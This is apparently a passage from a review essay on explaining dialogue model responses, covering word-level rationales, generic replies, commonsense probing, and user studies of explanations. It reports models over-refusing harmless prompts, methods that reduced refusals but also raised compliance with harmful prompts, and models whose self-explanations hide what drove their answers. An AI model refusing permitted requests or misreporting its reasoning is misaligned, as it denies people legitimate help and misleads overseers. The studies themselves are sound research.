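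Their replay procedure suggests a better way to measure the influence of the user's words. In the dinner conversation, a researcher could remove "she can't have dairy" from turn 1 and have the model write turn 2 again before measuring the probability of *tofu*. Nothing in turn 1 would then prompt the assistant to write *vegan*, so the measurement would include the influence that ordinary deletion misses. Each deletion requires generating new assistant turns, so the method is practical only for a few candidate passages. The later user messages also stay the same, which can make the replay incoherent. If the new turn 2 asked what food the sister likes, "About half an hour" would no longer answer it.

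## What selected words tell people, and what they leave out

People usually read a rationale to check something about the response. Suppose an assistant receives "I'm allergic to peanuts. What should I order at the Thai place?" and responds "The green curry is good". If the rationale is *order*, *Thai* and *place*, a developer has reason to suspect the model ignored the allergy. Tuan and colleagues mention this kind of check as a motive for explaining dialogue models, since developers want to know whether a response had a reasonable basis or was a random guess. They did not test whether LERG's explanations help anyone tell the difference.

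Rationales could also reveal that a model ignores the conversation. If words from earlier turns score near zero across hundreds of responses, the model probably makes little use of those turns. Tuan and colleagues suggest evaluating dialogue models with explanations, but only as future work. Sankar and colleagues had already found models that were insensitive to their input with a simpler method, disturbing the input and measuring the effect. An extractor would also show which words the model uses instead, such as *What* and *you* in the opening example.

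### Finding the word behind a refusal

Researchers have tested a third use, finding the word that set off an unwanted response. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 340 such prompts and labeled the words that might cause a refusal. They compared these labels with the words that three extractors selected for Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for masking individual tokens.

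These figures measure agreement with what people expected to cause a refusal, and people can be wrong. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training also teaches models to refuse the harmless wording that appears in harmful requests. If a training example asks for "a step-by-step plan to rob a bank", the model may come to associate "a step-by-step plan" with refusal. If it then refused to give "a step-by-step plan to paint a fence", an extractor that selected *step-by-step* could be right, but a benchmark that labels only alarming words would count it as wrong.

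A stronger test is to reduce the influence of the selected words and see whether the refusals stop. Yuan and colleagues did this in three ways, using words selected by SHAP. They told the model to ignore the words, had a language model rephrase the prompt, or reduced the model's attention to the words while slightly adjusting its output probabilities. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of two models, out of the four tested, complied with.

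| Change | Llama-2-13B, harmless | Llama-2-13B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 28.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Instruction to ignore the words | 92.1 | 30.5 | 93.0 | 71.0 |
| Rephrased prompt | 97.5 | 32.0 | 98.7 | 70.0 |
| Reduced attention to the words | 96.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

Every change made the models more willing to answer harmless prompts, which we would expect if the selected words had contributed to the refusals. However, the comparison doesn't include a version that ignores randomly chosen words, or one that rephrases the prompt without using the extractor. Rephrasing worked best, but it can change many words. The results show that the procedure reduces refusals, but they are weaker evidence that SHAP found the causes. The changes also made the models more willing to answer harmful prompts, especially when they reduced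 Llama-2-13B's attention to the selected words.

Refusals are easier to explain than most dialogue responses because the main question is whether the model complied, which makes the task close to classification. The extractors were also tested only on single prompts. In a separate set of role-play and other scenarios, Yuan and colleagues found that refusals became more common over 20 turns, with DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance falling from 70% to 56%. They did not report whether the extractors could find the causes of those refusals.

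### Three kinds of link between message and reply

Tuan and colleagues give the best examples of what selected words can reveal in ordinary conversation. They examined LERG's scores by hand and describe three kinds of link between a message and its reply. The simplest is word mapping, in which a word in the message corresponds directly to a word in the reply. They don't discuss word mappings further because attention can already find them.

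The second kind depends on meaning. In one exchange, LERG linked "hot potato" in the reply to words about reducing the price of gasoline. The reply calls the price cut a hot potato, meaning an awkward issue that nobody wants to handle. The phrases share no words, so a program that looked only for similar words would probably miss the link.

Tuan and colleagues call the third kind sociability. In their example, LERG linked "No" to the question mark in the message, and "thanks" to "would like", a polite way of saying "want". These links reflect the conventions of conversation, in which people are expected to answer questions and give thanks for polite offers.

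These category names are the researchers' interpretations. LERG's score shows that "would like" made "thanks" more likely, but the reason could be politeness or that the two often occur together in the training data. Replacing "would like" with "want" would help distinguish these explanations. If "thanks" remained just as likely, politeness would be a poor explanation. The study also doesn't report how often each kind of link occurred, so a few good examples may give too favorable an impression.

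In one typical error, LERG linked *carry* to *bags*, *suitcases* and *luggage*, which is sensible but incomplete because the relevant unit is "carry-on luggage". Tuan and colleagues note that the dialogue model may not have treated the phrase as a unit, or LERG may have described the model badly. They warn readers to use such explanations as a reference and not to rely on them fully.

A developer needs to tell the two possibilities apart because they require different repairs. If the message contains *carry-on*, the developer could replace it with *checked* and measure how the probability of each reply word changes. A large change that LERG's scores don't reflect would point to a fault in the explanation. If the probabilities hardly changed, the model probably made little use of the distinction between carry-on and checked luggage. Replacing the word is a better check here than deleting it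 again, because LERG's own scores come from deletions.

### Responses that fit almost any message

Some responses depend so little on the message that a rationale has hardly anything to explain. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of film-subtitle lines and listed its most likely responses to several questions. "I don't know" came first for "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?", with an average log-probability of −0.86, −0.91 and −0.79, respectively. These values differ by at most 0.12, so changing the question altered the probability by a factor of at most about 1.13 per token.

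The phrase is common, appearing in 0.45% of training sentences, so a model that learns to predict likely responses can give it a high probability whatever the message. To find more specific responses, Li and colleagues calculated how much the message adds to a response's log-probability, log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*). LERG_S divides this same total among the input words. The table gives invented probabilities for two responses to "What is your name?"

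| Response | Probability with the message | Probability without it | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| "My name is Robert" | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 5.30 |

Given the message, the model is 50 times as likely to reply "I don't know" as "My name is Robert". But the message makes "My name is Robert" 200 times as likely as it would otherwise be, and "I don't know" only 1.1 times as likely. A ranked list of the message's words for "I don't know" would still put some word first, however little that word contributed.

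Li and colleagues used an adjusted version of this difference to choose responses, which made their model's output less repetitive. In tests on film dialogue, distinct words rose from 0.56% to 1.84% of all words generated. This supports using the difference to identify generic responses. Today's assistants are far better than this model, but the same reasoning applies to their stock phrases, such as polite openings and offers of further help.

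Scores can cancel out, so the total can be small even when individual words in the message strongly affect the response. If *What* raised the log-probability of "I don't know" by 2 and *name* lowered it by 2, the total would be zero. An extractor should therefore check the largest individual scores as well as the total, and return no rationale if all of them are small.

### What no selection of words can contain

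Even a response that depends heavily on the message usually has causes outside it. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who learns that there is a buyer for the house and responds "I'm so happy". The obvious reason is that the person wanted to sell the house, but the conversation never mentions this. A rationale might contain *buyer* and *house*, but it can't contain the knowledge that connects them with happiness.

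Selected words also can't show what the model did with them. If a user asks "What is 12 times 15?" and the model responds "180", the natural rationale is *12*, *times* and *15*, whether the model calculated the answer or had memorized it. To tell which it did, researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's performance on less common numbers or an analysis of its internal computation.

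The input words also can't account for random sampling. A rationale can explain why a response had a certain probability, but not why the model produced it instead of another that was about equally likely, as with Bali and Fiji in the honeymoon conversation.

### Testing models on unstated reasons

Zhou and colleagues tested whether dialogue models use unstated reasons like the one in the house example. They took 1,200 conversations from four datasets and had a language model trained to explain events in stories write about 6,000 explanations of the final responses. Three people then judged whether each explanation was relevant, plausible and more than a repetition of an earlier turn. All three agreed that only 1,560 explanations, or 26%, met all three conditions.

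The researchers corrupted each valid explanation in two ways. A logical corruption kept the sentence readable but broke its reasoning, for example by changing "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" to "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house". Other logical corruptions negated the connection or substituted an explanation that the judges had rejected. A complete corruption made the sentence meaningless by shuffling or reversing its words, or by deleting 30% of them.

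They used these pairs in two tests. In the first, the model received the conversation with either the valid or the corrupted explanation, and passed if it gave the human response a higher probability with the valid one. In the second, the question "why" followed the response, and the model passed if it gave the valid explanation a higher probability than the corrupted one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 in both tests. The table shows the range across the four datasets.

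| Model | Response, logical | Response, complete | Explanation, logical | Explanation, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.57–0.64 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.91–0.93 |
| GPT-2 trained to use supplied facts | 0.49–0.50 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.96–0.97 |
| BlenderBot | 0.46–0.55 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.83–0.87 |
| BART-large | 0.48–0.52 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.88–0.94 |
| People (5% sample) | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0 |

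Most of the models could tell a normal sentence from a scrambled one when predicting the explanation, but their accuracy was close to chance when only the logic was wrong. For BlenderBot, even scrambling the explanation did not make the response less likely. The larger version of BART did no better on logic than the smaller one. After the researchers trained the smaller version on half of the valid explanations, its accuracy on logical corruptions was still only about 60%.

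The first test has an important weakness, because a model that already represented why a buyer would make someone happy might gain nothing from a sentence explaining it, and so might treat the valid and corrupted versions alike. The second test avoids this problem because the model has to predict the explanation itself. Its results are therefore better evidence that these models did not represent the reason in a usable way, although DialoGPT and BART oddly preferred the negated version of an explanation about 70% of the time.

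The study gives a reason not to infer a model's reasoning from the words an extractor selects. If an extractor selected *buyer* and *house* for one of these models, the model might have learned only that good news and "I'm so happy" often go together, but most readers would assume that it had connected a sale with happiness. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but readers would still have to guess the reasoning behind a list of selected words.

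### Reasons written in new sentences

A free-text rationale can state knowledge that selected words leave out. *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents DOCTOR, a model trained to write such rationales for dialogue. In one of its training conversations, Yovani has picked up the coffee mug that Viggo left on the counter, and Viggo thanks him. Yovani replies, "Any time. I know how much you love your coffee in the morning." According to the rationale, Yovani may want to show that he understands how important coffee is to Viggo. An extractor could select *coffee*, *mug* and *morning*, but it couldn't add this intention.

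To create the training data, Chae and colleagues gave ChatGPT each conversation together with the human response and asked for a rationale that led to that response. Each rationale consisted of a series of questions and answers about what the speakers had left unsaid. One filter removed rationales that looked as if ChatGPT had written them without the full conversation. Another compared the probability that a dialogue model gave to the human response with and without the rationale:

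$$\frac{P(y \mid z, x)}{P(y \mid x)} > 0.95$$

Here *z* is the rationale, *x* the conversation and *y* the human response. Because the threshold is below 1, a rationale could pass even if it made the response slightly less likely. The two filters removed about a quarter of the candidates and left 367,000 rationales for 10,000 conversations. DOCTOR, which has 1.3 billion parameters, then learned to write similar rationales from the conversation alone.

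A separate dialogue model receives DOCTOR's rationale along with the conversation and writes the response. With ChatGPT as the dialogue model, human judges found the responses written with DOCTOR's rationales more natural in 67% of comparisons and more specific in 58%, but not significantly more consistent or engaging. When ChatGPT wrote its own rationales, judges still found the responses based on DOCTOR's more natural in 67% of comparisons.

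These results show that the rationales can improve responses, which was the method's purpose, but not that they describe how the dialogue model works. DOCTOR learned from explanations that ChatGPT wrote to justify human replies, and the dialogue model can ignore all or part of what DOCTOR writes. But since the rationale is part of the dialogue model's input, a researcher could apply LERG to it. If removing the sentence about Viggo's love of coffee left the response just as likely, that sentence would be a poor explanation of the response, even if it sounded reasonable.

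### How accurately models explain themselves

Users can also ask an assistant why it gave a response. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that the answers contain information about how the model behaves. The researchers asked other language models to predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Very weak models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently better.

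*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a more direct test, in which a model had to edit a text to change its own decision about it. A model can do this reliably only if it identifies what the decision depends on. Larger models did better. Using rationales in the prompt to guide the edits made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful, since they changed the model's decision less often.

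Other studies have found explanations that leave out the real cause. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt. The models, including recent ones trained to reason at length, often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports a similar problem. Models asked why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic gave standard statements about safety that seldom revealed what had led to their decisions.

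Selected words could be especially useful when an assistant's explanation omits something that influenced its response. Suppose a user writes "I think it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" and the assistant responds "Sydney" and cites the city's size and importance. An extractor could remove "I think it's Sydney" and measure how the response's probability changes. This could reveal the suggestion's influence without relying on the assistant's explanation, but it couldn't explain why the suggestion had that effect.

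Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model for an explanation can lower the accuracy of its answer, and that the explanation may differ each time the model runs. An extractor applied to a fixed response avoids the first problem because it doesn't add a request for reasons to the prompt. It can still give different results on different runs if it relies on random samples of words.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

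An explanation should help people judge when to trust a response, but it can also make them trust a wrong one. *Position* (2025, later updated) describes a 2026 study in which people saw a model's answers, which they couldn't check themselves, either alone or with the model's written reasoning. The reasoning increased their trust whether or not the answer was correct, so they accepted more wrong answers. Highlighted words might have a smaller effect because they are less persuasive than fluent prose, but the study didn't test them.

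In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues built a chat interface that let users question a model about its predictions. They studied whether several kinds of explanation, including highlighted words, helped people predict a model's output. The three models the interface explains are classifiers and do not generate dialogue responses. One labels turns in a conversation as statements, questions, requests or commitments, another answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and the third detects offensive posts.

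In the prediction study, each participant received nine texts and a series of explanations for each, in random order. After every explanation, the participant could guess the classifier's output or ask for the next explanation. The table shows how often people guessed correctly after using each kind of explanation, and how often they rated it helpful.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated helpful |
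|---|---|---|
| Important words | 91.43% | 82.86% |
| Important sentences | 90.00% | 60.00% |
| Free-text rationale | 94.74% | 68.42% |
| Edited text meant to change the prediction | 85.00% | 25.00% |
| Similar training examples | 88.46% | 61.54% |

Important words did well on both measures, but the study is too small to rank the explanations. It had only six participants, four of whom co-wrote the paper. The percentages are consistent with 32 correct guesses out of 35 for important words and 18 out of 19 for free-text rationales. One more wrong guess would have lowered the figure for free-text rationales to 89.5%, below the figure for important words.

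The table also has no result for people who saw only the text, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Many answers may have been easy to guess, such as whether a classifier would label a string of insults as offensive. Participants needed about four turns on average before guessing, so most guesses probably depended on several explanations. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people need a combination of explanations. They also report that some explanations created false trust and led participants to the wrong prediction.

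The free-text rationales had an advantage in this test. A separate language model wrote them to justify the classifier's label, so a sentence about "insults related to body shaming" makes it nearly obvious that the label is "offensive". Such a rationale can lead to a correct guess even if the classifier relied on something else.

In another part of the study, ten students rated individual explanations. They rated 42% of the word highlights and 63% of the free-text rationales as helpful. In the prediction study, however, participants rated highlights as helpful more often than free-text rationales. The small samples may explain the difference, or highlights may be more useful when people have a specific question to answer and can combine them with other explanations.

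For generated responses, the nearest evidence is the multiple-choice study of LERG, in which people used the selected words to recognize a human reply but didn't have to predict what the model would do. A better test for dialogue would show people several of a model's responses with their rationales, then ask whether changing a word in a new message would change the model's response. A second group would see the same responses without rationales, and the difference in accuracy would measure how much people learned about the model from the selected words.
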